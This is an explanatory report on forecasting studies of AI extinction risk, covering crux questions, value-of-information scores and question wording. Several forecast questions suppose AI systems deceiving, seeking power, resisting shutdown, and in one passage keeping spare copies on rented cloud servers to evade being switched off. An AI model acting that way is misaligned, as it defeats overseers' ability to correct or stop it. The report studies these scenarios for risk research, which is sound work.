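A positive answer would raise the skeptics' median tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Many of them distrusted theoretical arguments about what AI might do and wanted observable evidence, which a positive answer would provide. One skeptic, James, still objected that the abilities might exist only in a weak form, that the question didn't require an AI to harm anyone, and that people would probably respond to the discovery by strengthening their safeguards.

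But the skeptics gave only a 1% probability to evaluators finding these abilities by the end of 2030, so that outcome contributes little to the expected convergence. Most of the convergence comes from the case where evaluators have not found them by then. The concerned median would then fall from 25% to 22.78%, because several more years of progress would have passed without these abilities. The skeptics' median would not change, and about nine tenths of the gap would remain. During the two-month study, the concerned median fell by more than those 2.22 percentage points.

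The 22.78% is the median of figures that the researchers calculated from participants' other answers. Small changes in those answers can change such figures a lot. If a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1%, gives an event a 5% chance, and would raise the estimate to 1% if it happened, the implied risk if it doesn't happen is 0.053%. If the skeptic had said 2% instead of 1%, that implied risk would be zero, and any answer above 2% would contradict the skeptic's other forecasts.

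The effect also varies a lot between pairs. Riley, who was concerned, put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and gave the evaluation question a 55% chance of a yes. Riley would go to 35% after a yes and about 24% after a no. Flint, a skeptic, put catastrophe at 1.1%, gave a yes only a 1% chance, and would barely change the 1.1% estimate after either answer. By the study's measure, which uses a pooled probability of 10% for a yes, the question would remove 23% of their disagreement. If Riley's 55% is correct, the expected reduction is only about 2%.

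The question is a lopsided way to score the forecasters. If we treat the medians as two people's forecasts, a yes would favor the concerned side by 25 to 1, while a no would favor the skeptics by only about 1.3 to 1, because a concerned forecaster who gives the event a 25% chance already expects it not to happen. Skeptics would need about ten independent noes on questions like this one to reach odds of roughly 20 to 1 in their favor.

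Concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Xander thought it would bring the danger closer and added ten percentage points. Zoe would be slightly less worried, because a yes would show that people were testing models well enough to catch such behavior. Riley and Yael weren't sure how these effects balanced out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong also questioned the wording. The reader thought that one criterion was much harder than the rest for models built to run on specialized hardware, and would take a team of human engineers to meet.

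### Questions that would drive the camps apart

The most divergent question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs.

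For the median pair, this question would increase disagreement by 10.33%. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of changing their minds. If they did, Riley's probability of catastrophe would fall from 30% to 15%, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 34%. Claire, the skeptic in the pair, would stay at one in a billion either way. She gave the researchers only a 1% chance of changing their minds, which lowers the pooled probability to about 5%, so the calculation gives most of the weight to the outcome in which Riley becomes more worried.

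Since the skeptics hardly move, the gap depends almost entirely on how the concerned person's estimate of the risk changes. The skeptics also thought most of these events less likely than the concerned camp did, so the pooled forecast gives "no" a higher probability than the concerned person does. If the event would be bad news, a "no" lowers the concerned person's estimate, which makes the question convergent. A "no" on an event that would be good news raises the estimate and makes the question divergent. This is why dangerous abilities, sudden gains in efficiency and war between major powers are among the convergent cruxes, while reassured researchers, new policies and an international pause are among the divergent ones.

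As with Blake and Yael, the result depends on whose forecast of the event we use. With Riley's own forecast of 20%, the expected percentage-point gap with Claire would not change.

### Whose change of mind would count

Among questions resolving by 2030, the one with the highest VOI for each camp was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The concerned camp's was the question about the five alignment researchers, and the skeptics' was whether the median XPT superforecaster, who put the risk of AI extinction at about 0.4% in 2022, would put it at 5% or more in 2030.

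Trust between the camps was weaker, and the skeptics showed less of it. A change of mind among superforecasters had a VOI of 0.43% of the maximum for the median concerned participant, while a change of mind among alignment researchers had a VOI of zero for the median skeptic. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecast. Gus said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

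Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were just planning to copy their peers. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. This inference is sensible, but the crux is unhelpful because it doesn't identify the evidence. The skeptics' answers also show how firmly they held their position. Most of them were superforecasters, yet their median would be only 1% even if the median superforecaster said 5% or more.

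The other leading questions reflect what each camp was unsure about. The skeptics doubted that anything could kill everyone, so questions about lethal technology mattered to them. They also doubted that AI would seek power, and wanted to know whether developers would have to shut down an expensive system because it sought power, or whether an AI would swing an election on its own initiative. The concerned camp cared most about progress on alignment and war between major powers. Such a war would raise their median forecast to 40%.

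The researchers conclude that, apart from the questions about peers, the camps' top cruxes did not overlap. But they ranked the questions by raw VOI, which is a poor way to compare people whose initial forecasts differ widely. By percent of maximum VOI, the evaluation question ranks second for the skeptics and fifth for the concerned camp among questions resolving by 2030, so the camps shared at least one important uncertainty.

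The best question for an individual also typically had a higher VOI than their camp's shared favorite. The median skeptic's best question had a VOI of 9.53% of the maximum, about eight times that of the skeptics' favorite. The median concerned participant's had 5.29%, a little over twice that of the concerned camp's favorite. Some of this difference may be luck, because the highest of 37 rough estimates tends to be too high. But it also suggests that people in each camp had quite different reasons for their forecasts, so a question designed for "the skeptics" might suit only a few of them.

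### Did the camps understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The camps might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about how to reason in general. Critics of the XPT had favored the first explanation, because many XPT participants had little exposure to the arguments for AI risk.

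At the end of the collaboration, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two camps' lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The skeptics knew that the concerned camp was worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial pressure to be careless. The researchers call this moderate evidence that the camps did not misunderstand each other in their summary, but strong evidence in their conclusion.

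The two camps seem to have understood each other only moderately well. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' lists left out the first point on the concerned camp's list, that survival would also require many things to go right. People can repeat most of an opposing case and still miss the part that persuades its supporters. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, while one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

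Such small changes in belief are not unusual for projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had often run new studies together, whereas the AI participants had mostly arguments to go on, along with that spring's news.

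### How much the near-term questions explain

The two camps would still disagree about risk if they assumed the same events by 2030, so their different expectations for that period don't fully explain the disagreement. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the concerned camp's median risk estimate would be 25% and the skeptical camp's 1%. The medians would be closest, at 17% and 1.3%, if AI caused two deadly disasters, the second much larger than the first. Neither answer to any of the 37 questions would bring the medians within a factor of ten of each other.

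Some of this is unavoidable, because the skeptics' low starting forecasts rule out large expected changes and 2030 is a long way from 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that a single question is unlikely to settle a large disagreement, because if such a question existed, the two sides would already disagree less. That doesn't necessarily follow, since two people can agree on exactly what an answer would mean and still disagree widely about how likely that answer is, though nobody in the study found a question like that.

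The camps may also have imagined different events when reading the same question. Asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a concerned participant might think of a system holding off a powerful government, while a skeptic might think of a minor incident that technically meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would react identically to the same real event. The researchers, who credit this point to Alex Lawsen, think better wording would reduce the problem but not remove it.

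A more serious limitation is that participants considered one event at a time. Nobody gave a forecast for a world in which evaluators had found dangerous abilities, an AI had written and released its own successor, and developers had shut down a system because it sought power. Several surprises together might move a skeptic much further than any one of them, but these events would probably occur together, so the second would be less surprising after the first. The institute lists the correlations between cruxes among its open questions. As a rough guide, if each crux removed 5.35% of the remaining disagreement, halving the disagreement would take 13 cruxes, and the study found only one or two that strong.

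The individual forecasts were not very stable either. In the ten-minute version of the question about two deadly disasters, the concerned camp's median forecast of catastrophe would rise to 37% if the disasters happened. In the one-hour version it would be 17%, below the camp's starting point. One concerned participant gave 90% and another gave 6%. With so few participants, most of the differences in rank between questions could be due to chance. Only a few rankings held up when the researchers allowed for this, including those of the concerned camp's top questions.

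### Where the camps agree about the long run

The camps had similar expectations about when AI would become powerful. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans at mental tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned camp gave 88%. But when the organizers asked for the year by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned camp's median answer was 2045. The skeptics' was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen.

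The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few percent of tasks might be very important and still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Machines might take much longer to master physical work than mental work. Companies or governments might also decide not to deploy powerful AI; the skeptics' median probability for this was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned camp. Despite their doubts about physical work, a question about whether a robot could assemble a complicated model car by 2030 had no value for the median skeptic, because it was about a single demonstration and the skeptics' doubts were about how long machines would take to become useful and widespread.

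The organizers also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale because of AI.

| At least one bad outcome | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned camp sees a 40% chance of a bad outcome within 1,000 years and the skeptics see a 30% chance. (The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Rosenberg and colleagues treat these estimates as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods.

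Much of the agreement comes from the wider definition. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times as high as the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and 1.3 times as high over 1,000 years. The skeptics thought AI could do great harm, and many considered even their own estimates worrying, but they doubted that AI would end humanity, especially this century.

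The camps disagreed most widely about AI causing extinction without a human intending it. The median probability that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 was 12% among concerned participants and 0.02% among skeptics. The medians for people using AI to wipe out humanity were 0.5% and 0.03%. So the main disagreement was about what goals an advanced AI would have. Blake argued that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI could wipe out humans without hating them. It might see them as a threat to its control of resources, or destroy what they need to live while pursuing something else.

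One long-range question shows why even a clear prediction might not help. The organizers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned forecasts ranged from 15% to 75% and the skeptical ones from 0.1% to 11.2%. But ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower one, and four no difference. Some thought it would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI had arrived. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, distinguishes factual premises from causal ones. Here the camps disagreed about the facts, and members of each camp also disagreed among themselves about what would follow from them.

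### Different ideas about what needs proving

The last of the four explanations is about how people reason. Participants in both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The skeptics thought it extraordinary that humanity might die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned camp thought it extraordinary that humans might go on living safely beside something much more intelligent, given what happened to many large animals when humans arrived.

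Teshi, a concerned participant, described the two approaches as "default-success" and "default-failure". A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. If there are four and each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.16%. A concerned person lists the things that must go right. If there are four and each has a 95% chance, humanity survives 81% of the time and the risk is about 19%. The assumed probabilities are made up and neither set looks extreme, but the resulting risks are close to the two camps' final medians.

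Both calculations are wrong if the steps are related. An AI that has already escaped human control is more likely to succeed at the next steps, so the skeptic's later steps may be much more than 20% likely. Similarly, a society that has solved one safety problem may be better at solving the next, which would make the concerned person's total too high. Near-term evidence could help us estimate individual steps, but we can't use it to decide whether to begin by assuming success or failure.

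Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned camp gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary interpreted this differently. One suggested that people who predict a break with history must argue from theory, while those who expect continuity can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to rely on them, and that the AI argument's failure to persuade people with strong forecasting records should count heavily against it. A third asked whether the concerned participants trust such arguments on other subjects or only on AI. The institute would also like to know this, and to test whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than others.

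## Finding and writing questions that separate the camps

In the 2023 collaboration, participants came up with questions between arguments with the other camp. McCaslin and colleagues tried a more methodical approach at the same institute over roughly the same period, from May 2022 to October 2023. They interviewed specialists one at a time, turned the specialists' ideas into forecasting questions, and had other people estimate how informative the answers would be. The resulting questions seem much more informative than popular ones, but many are worded in ways that would spoil a test between the camps.

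### From an interview to a ranked question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They wanted people with every combination of high or low risk estimates and expectations of fast or slow AI progress. But they found the experts through their own contacts and their funder's, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. Only one put it below 1%, so the researchers added the superforecasters to represent lower estimates.

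Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability for the ultimate question, AI-caused extinction by 2100. Next they named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this probability a lot. They then gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened.

They usually then looked for a second event and a third, each time assuming that the earlier ones had occurred. The suggested dates for the three events were 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree like those in the 2022 plan. Interviewees needed only about ten minutes of instruction. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

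Most of the ideas were too vague to score. One was that AI would lock many people "out of control of their own destiny" in some area of administration. A team of question writers drafted several versions of each idea and looked for cases where a version would give a misleading yes or no. They also adjusted the thresholds so that the answer would not be obvious in advance. They produced 75 questions, though they never finished wording some of them.

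Eight skeptical superforecasters, all of whom took part in the 2023 collaboration, then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers chose a shorter list using these forecasts and colleagues' guesses about what concerned experts would say. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question on the shorter list, giving the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. Eleven concerned experts did the same for three or six questions each, so only four to six of them answered any one question. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), as a percentage of the maximum possible.

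### What the interviews produced

The skeptics' average probability of extinction was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%. The table shows some of the questions they rated.

| Event | Deadline | Skeptics' forecast | Experts' forecast | VOI, skeptics | VOI, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | not asked | 6.34% | not asked |
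| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 16% | 37% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 17% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 54% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts say extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 25% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI from a leading lab behaves deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 66% | 0.98% | 0.85% |
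| Human-machine intelligence parity (a platform question) | 2040 | 53% | 60% | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| No AI is both generally capable and demonstrably aligned | 2070 | 34% | 46% | 0.37% | 14.71% |

"Administrative disempowerment" means that, by 2030, AI systems in at least one country do at least one of the following:

- keep 1% of the population from a significant part of their money for a year, or freeze assets worth 0.5% of national output for as long
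- stop 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from some kinds of housing or jobs for a year

For comparison, the researchers chose ten AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, mainly by how many people had taken part. The superforecasters rated 13 interview questions, and nine of them scored higher than all ten from the sites. Among questions resolving by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of question were equally good). For later deadlines the ratio was 11,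 but that could more easily be chance (p = .10). A question about whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess scored 0.00%.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers had already filtered the interview questions, while they had chosen the platform questions for their popularity. To check the filter, they kept a random two of the interview questions that had done badly in the first round. The superforecasters' scores for these were 0.02% and 0.26%, about as low as for the platform questions. Two questions are too few to be conclusive, but the filtering may have contributed as much as the interviews did to the interview questions' better scores.

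One forecaster accounted for most of the average score of 3.55% for administrative disempowerment. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the event happened, for a score of 25%. Without that answer, the average would be about 0.5%, and the interview questions resolving by 2030 would be about six times as informative as the platform ones instead of nine. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same person's forecasts for the same wording gave a score of 1.8%. Across all the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' scores from the one-minute round had almost no correlation with their later ones (0.03). The top score of 6.34% also depended on one person's strong opinion, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The average advantage over platform questions is therefore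 more reliable than the ranking of individual questions.

The experts rated questions with deadlines from 2040 to 2070 as, on average, about nine times as informative as those for 2030 (5.9% against 0.63% of the maximum). If they are right, most of what would change their minds will happen too late to be of much use.

A high VOI also doesn't mean a question separates the camps. The question about deceptive AI was the best of the 2030 questions for scoring the forecasters. If the experts' forecast of 66% is right, they would outscore the skeptics, who gave 32%, by 0.24 nats on average, and it would take about 12 independent questions like it to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the experts' favor. On the question about deep learning revenue, the skeptics gave the higher forecast.

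In early 2024, seven of the skeptical superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction given different combinations of answers to four questions, which were about mass deaths, administrative disempowerment, cheap pathogens, and the shutdown of an AI that sought power. Their average would rise by a factor of 10.7 if all four events happened, to about 10%, which would put them on the edge of the concerned camp. It would fall by about 70% if none happened. The group's average before considering these combinations was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey. One person had gone from 1% to 4.2%, which has a large effect on the average of a group of seven, and another had gone from 0.1% to 0.4%. The researchers could not tell whether the news or the exercise itself had changed their minds.

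The method is labor-intensive. It took more than 20 interviews and a team of writers, and experts who had enjoyed being interviewed were much less willing to spend time rating questions. Staff stood in for them in the first round but were poor substitutes. The question that the experts rated second for 2030, about AI buying goods on its own, was one of two drawn from those the staff had rejected. The researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, and suggest that language models or paid crowds might do some of the writing and filtering. A language model could propose events or search for loopholes, but finding out what would change a skeptic's mind still requires conditional forecasts from skeptics.

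In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question and four of the best indicators on Metaculus, so that anyone could forecast them separately and in conditional pairs.

### Answers that count only on a technicality

The expert who suggested administrative disempowerment imagined AI doing serious harm and people failing to respond properly. The final criteria don't require a failed response, or that the AI act against anyone's wishes. They would cover a government that used face recognition to keep 4% of its residents off trains for three months. For comparison, the question writers mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime. An automated fraud filter that locked that many people out of their savings for a year would pass the 1% threshold in Britain. Skeptics and concerned forecasters might therefore picture different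 events when they answer, such as the fraud filter for a skeptic and people losing control of their government for a concerned forecaster.

The question about deceptive AI could resolve yes even more easily. One of its three criteria is that a leading lab publicly reports "deceptive" behavior in one of its own advanced systems. The system need not have harmed anyone or even left the lab. Much of the gap between 32% and 66% could therefore reflect disagreement about how often labs will publish such reports. Similarly, the question about AI seeking power would resolve yes if a developer disabled a $5 million system because it had tried to hack something or to manipulate a person into helping it.

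To prevent this, question writers can describe the least impressive event that would count and ask both camps whether it would change their minds. If it would not, the threshold is too low. When a question has several alternative criteria, as administrative disempowerment does, forecasters should give a separate probability for each. Writing down the event they had in mind also helps readers tell whether the camps were forecasting the same thing.

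A serious incident would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it could also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" (an alarming but limited incident) as without one. The question about mass deaths deals with this ambiguity by including the response. It resolves yes only if AI kills more than a million people within a year without any human intending it, and a panel finds within two years that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. The second condition removes the reassuring interpretation, but it also makes a yes less likely and requires a difficult judgment from the panel.

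### Who decides, and whose opinion counts

Several of the questions have judges from only one camp. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about the danger from advanced AI that can plan and understand its strategic situation, would judge whether such a system exists by 2030. That question resolves yes if he says he is at least 90% confident that one does. If he is unavailable, researchers from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, would nominate a panel. Another question can resolve yes if Chris Olah, an AI safety researcher, judges that progress in understanding the inner workings of language models has been unusually good. The leaders of the safety organization Redwood Research would make a similar judgment for a third question.

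Judges such as Carlsmith may well be fair and know more than anyone else about the subject. But a skeptic who gives a low probability to Carlsmith's question could expect either that such systems won't exist or that Carlsmith will be slow to say they do. A skeptic who loses could also reject the verdict. A judge is unnecessary when a measurement can settle the question. Otherwise, the camps can nominate equal numbers of panel members and agree on a chair before anyone forecasts.

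Other questions resolve on people's opinions. One would resolve yes if the safety leads at four AI organizations gave a median probability above 50% that a highly capable AI built with 2030 methods would cause extinction within 20 years. Another depends partly on whether the leaders of alignment organizations think their field's research, including their own, has reduced the chance of someone building a dangerous AI by at most 10%. Like the 2023 cruxes about peers changing their minds, these questions do not identify the evidence behind the answer.

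The remedy is to ask a follow-up question: "If you would be reassured by those safety leads becoming less worried, what do you think they would have to see first?" The answer might be a method that reliably detects when a model is lying. A skeptic can also forecast whether such a method will pass a stated test by 2030.

### Triggers with two readings

The best convergent crux in the 2023 collaboration depended partly on whether AI systems could avoid being switched off "in the wild", which its criteria explained as successfully resisting attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. A LessWrong reader questioned this wording in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, saying it could describe an easy task or a hard one. The easy task would be to rent space from several cloud computing companies and keep spare copies of the AI there, ready to start if another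 copy went down, while the hard one would be to break into secure private computing clusters and run across them.

Suppose Anna and Bert, the hypothetical forecasters from earlier, agree that the easy version has a 40% chance and the hard one 5%. If Anna has the easy version in mind and Bert the hard one, they will answer 40% and 5%. Anna's expected lead if she is right will then appear to be 0.56 nats, more than on most of the real questions above, even though she and Bert agree about both versions.

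Better criteria would state who is trying to shut the system down, with what powers and for how long. For example, they might require at least one copy to keep running for 14 days while ten engineers try to stop it with the full cooperation of the cloud companies. If both versions of the question matter, the organizers can ask each separately.

Questions are also harder to forecast when they are vague about which source settles them. The question about deep learning revenue resolves yes if at least one of four market research firms reports the required growth. These firms may define the market differently, so a forecaster has to guess how far the highest of the four figures will be above the others. Naming one firm, or using the median of all four, would solve the problem.

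### Answer formats that change the answer

A dispute in November 2025 shows that a question's answer options can matter as much as its wording of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, about three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. A critic objected that this was already very fast progress, and that people who expected less had no option to choose.

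One of the report's authors replied that panelists chose the scenario closest to their expectations, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that a complete set of scenarios would have made the survey too long, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That last point supports part of the criticism, since people who disagree this much about the present will not understand a description of the future the same way.

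The critic also objected that the institute had presented the panel's average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. Panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which gave the institute something it could score and reward. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will choose that scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Both might answer 23%, although the first thinks rapid progress will not happen. By early December the institute had rewritten the result as a forecast of how the panel would vote.

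A test between the camps needs probabilities because the log score is calculated from them. The institute could have asked for the probability that more than half the panel would choose "rapid", and offered a fourth scenario with almost no progress. If organizers suspect that the question format affects answers, they can give two versions to randomly chosen halves of the group. The effect can be large, as shown by the difference between the public's answers in percentages and in odds.

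### Separating danger from speed

McCaslin and colleagues labeled the platform questions by topic, and nearly half of the labels were for AI capabilities or investment. Such questions are easy to score, but they mostly test how fast people expect AI to improve. Someone can consider the risk low because they expect slow progress, or because they think even very advanced AI will be manageable.

Two versions of Bert could both put the probability of catastrophe at 0.5%. The first thinks AI has a 5% chance of becoming powerful enough to be dangerous this century, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The second puts those chances at 90% and about 0.56%. If AI advances quickly, the first Bert scores badly and ought to become much more worried. The second scores as well as a concerned forecaster and has no reason to change his mind.

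The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration were closer to the second Bert, since most of them expected powerful AI by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, though it is much discussed. McCaslin and colleagues found something similar with the question about human-machine parity by 2040. The skeptics gave it 53% and the experts 60%, but on average the skeptics would be no more worried if it happened. In the survey that followed the XPT, the experts' median for extinction was roughly nine times the superforecasters', and still roughly six times conditional on AGI by 2070. Different expectations about speed therefore seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

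A conditional question can test beliefs about harm separately from beliefs about the speed of AI progress. For example, if AI systems reach level X by date D, will harm Y follow within a year? If they don't reach X by D, the question is void and nobody is scored on it. If they do, forecasters are scored only on their predictions about Y, regardless of how early or late they expected X. A separate forecast of whether systems will reach X by D then tests their beliefs about speed.

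Fixed dates caused a related problem in the interviews. McCaslin and colleagues began by asking everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these years didn't suit people who expected AI to advance quickly, so the team let interviewees choose their own. None of their questions depends on AI reaching a particular capability, and the closest one depends on spending. It asks whether, within three years of the world's total spending on computing for machine learning reaching $1 trillion, a panel will strongly agree that alignment looks difficult and that most commercially useful systems would be dangerous, while the US Congress pays little attention. The experts rated this second among all their questions, at 10.19% of the maximum. Unfortunately, the answer would depend mostly on the opinion of a panel nominated by Open Philanthropy's leaders.

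Some conditional questions will be void, so organizers need to write more of them. A lab might also reach X and keep the system to itself. The absence of harm would then be weak evidence about how dangerous the system is, so it is better to define X by what people can buy or use. If X arrives together with strict new laws, the laws could be the reason no harm follows, so a low conditional forecast of harm can reflect confidence in the machines or in governments.

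### From a vague idea to a finished question

The following example and all its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a concerned forecaster says that once AI can work alone for weeks, it will start doing serious damage that nobody asked for. A skeptic replies that it will just be a more useful tool.

The first step is to choose an event that both camps would recognize as what they disagree about. The event should be harm that results when an AI, while pursuing a task, takes steps that no one requested or intended. Damage by criminals who use AI should not count, because the skeptic already expects that. An ordinary malfunction should not count either, such as a trading program that loses a fortune because someone typed the wrong number.

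The next step is to choose the damage threshold. At $10,000, both camps might say 99%, and at $1 trillion, both might say almost zero. A quick trial with a few people from each camp might show that their forecasts differ most at around $100 million.

The writers need a test for the capability that already exists when people make their forecasts, because otherwise X could fail simply because nobody measured it. They also need five judges for the harm. Each camp nominates two, and those four choose a chair. A yes requires four votes, so at least one nominee from each camp has to agree. This makes a yes somewhat harder to get, but the forecasters know the rule in advance and can allow for it.

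The finished question might be:

> By December 31, 2027, will an AI system that is on sale to the public complete at least half of an agreed set of software tasks, each of which takes a skilled person at least 160 hours? If so, within 365 days of that result, will AI systems cause at least $100 million in losses to people or organizations other than their developers and operators by taking actions that no person requested or intended? The panel will decide within 90 days of the end of that 365-day period. If no system passes the test by the 2027 deadline, the second question is void.

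Each forecaster then gives four probabilities. Anna and Bert, who still put catastrophe at 20% and 0.5%, might answer as follows.

| Probability | Anna | Bert |
|---|---|---|
| A system passes the test in time | 60% | 60% |
| The harm follows, if a system passes | 50% | 10% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if a system passes and the harm follows | 32% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if a system passes and the harm does not follow | 18% | 0.3% |

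The organizers should check these against each forecaster's overall estimate. Anna's answers imply a 12.5% chance of catastrophe if no system passes in time, and Bert's imply about 0.4%. Both are possible, so neither forecaster has to revise anything.

Anna and Bert give the same probability that a system will pass the test, so that result alone would not favor either of them. If a system passes, the odds shift toward Anna by 5 to 1 if the harm follows and toward Bert by 1.8 to 1 if it does not. If Anna's forecasts are right, each question like this one would shift the log odds toward her by 0.31 nats on average, allowing for the 40% chance that the second part is void. About ten independent questions would then be enough, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1.

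The question would do much less to bring Anna and Bert together. If the harm follows, Bert's estimate rises sixfold, but Anna's rises too, and the gap between them grows from 19.5 to 29 percentage points. On the measure of disagreement that VOD uses, they are 0.76 nats apart today and would be 0.79 apart after a yes and still 0.76 apart after a no.

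## What has been observed so far on the chosen indicators

In 2023, both camps thought AI would probably not solve any of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2030. By the end of November 2026, it seemed to have solved two. Neither camp had expected such a result to change its view of the risk much, so the proofs are mainly a test of the forecasters' accuracy.

All but one of the 37 questions have deadlines around 2030, and before its deadline a question can only resolve yes. Researchers at Open Philanthropy would judge some of the questions, and others have no named judge. Until a named judge rules, saying that a question has resolved yes is only an interpretation of its wording.

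The table shows eight of the questions. The last four columns give each camp's median probability of existential catastrophe if the answer is yes and if it is no, as Rosenberg and colleagues recorded or calculated it.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned forecast | Skeptical forecast | Concerned, after yes | Concerned, after no | Skeptical, after yes | Skeptical, after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 22.78% | 1% | 0.10% |
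| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 17.78% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI reliably writes long, bug-free programs | 65% | 70% | 25% | 16% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% | 20% | 23.75% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI plays a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks | 20% | 10% | 21% | 21% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
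| Enforced international pause of six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 21.75% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Hundredfold efficiency gain within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 23.06% | 0.30% | 0.10% |

### Two famous problems in mathematics

The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The answer would be yes if an AI system was "responsible for" the solution to at least one, meaning that people had identified the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would decide.

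On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had solved one of the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI concludes that it can. The Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI said its system had established the two that amount to a disproof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once over about 88 hours.

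OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though the proof faced further scrutiny.

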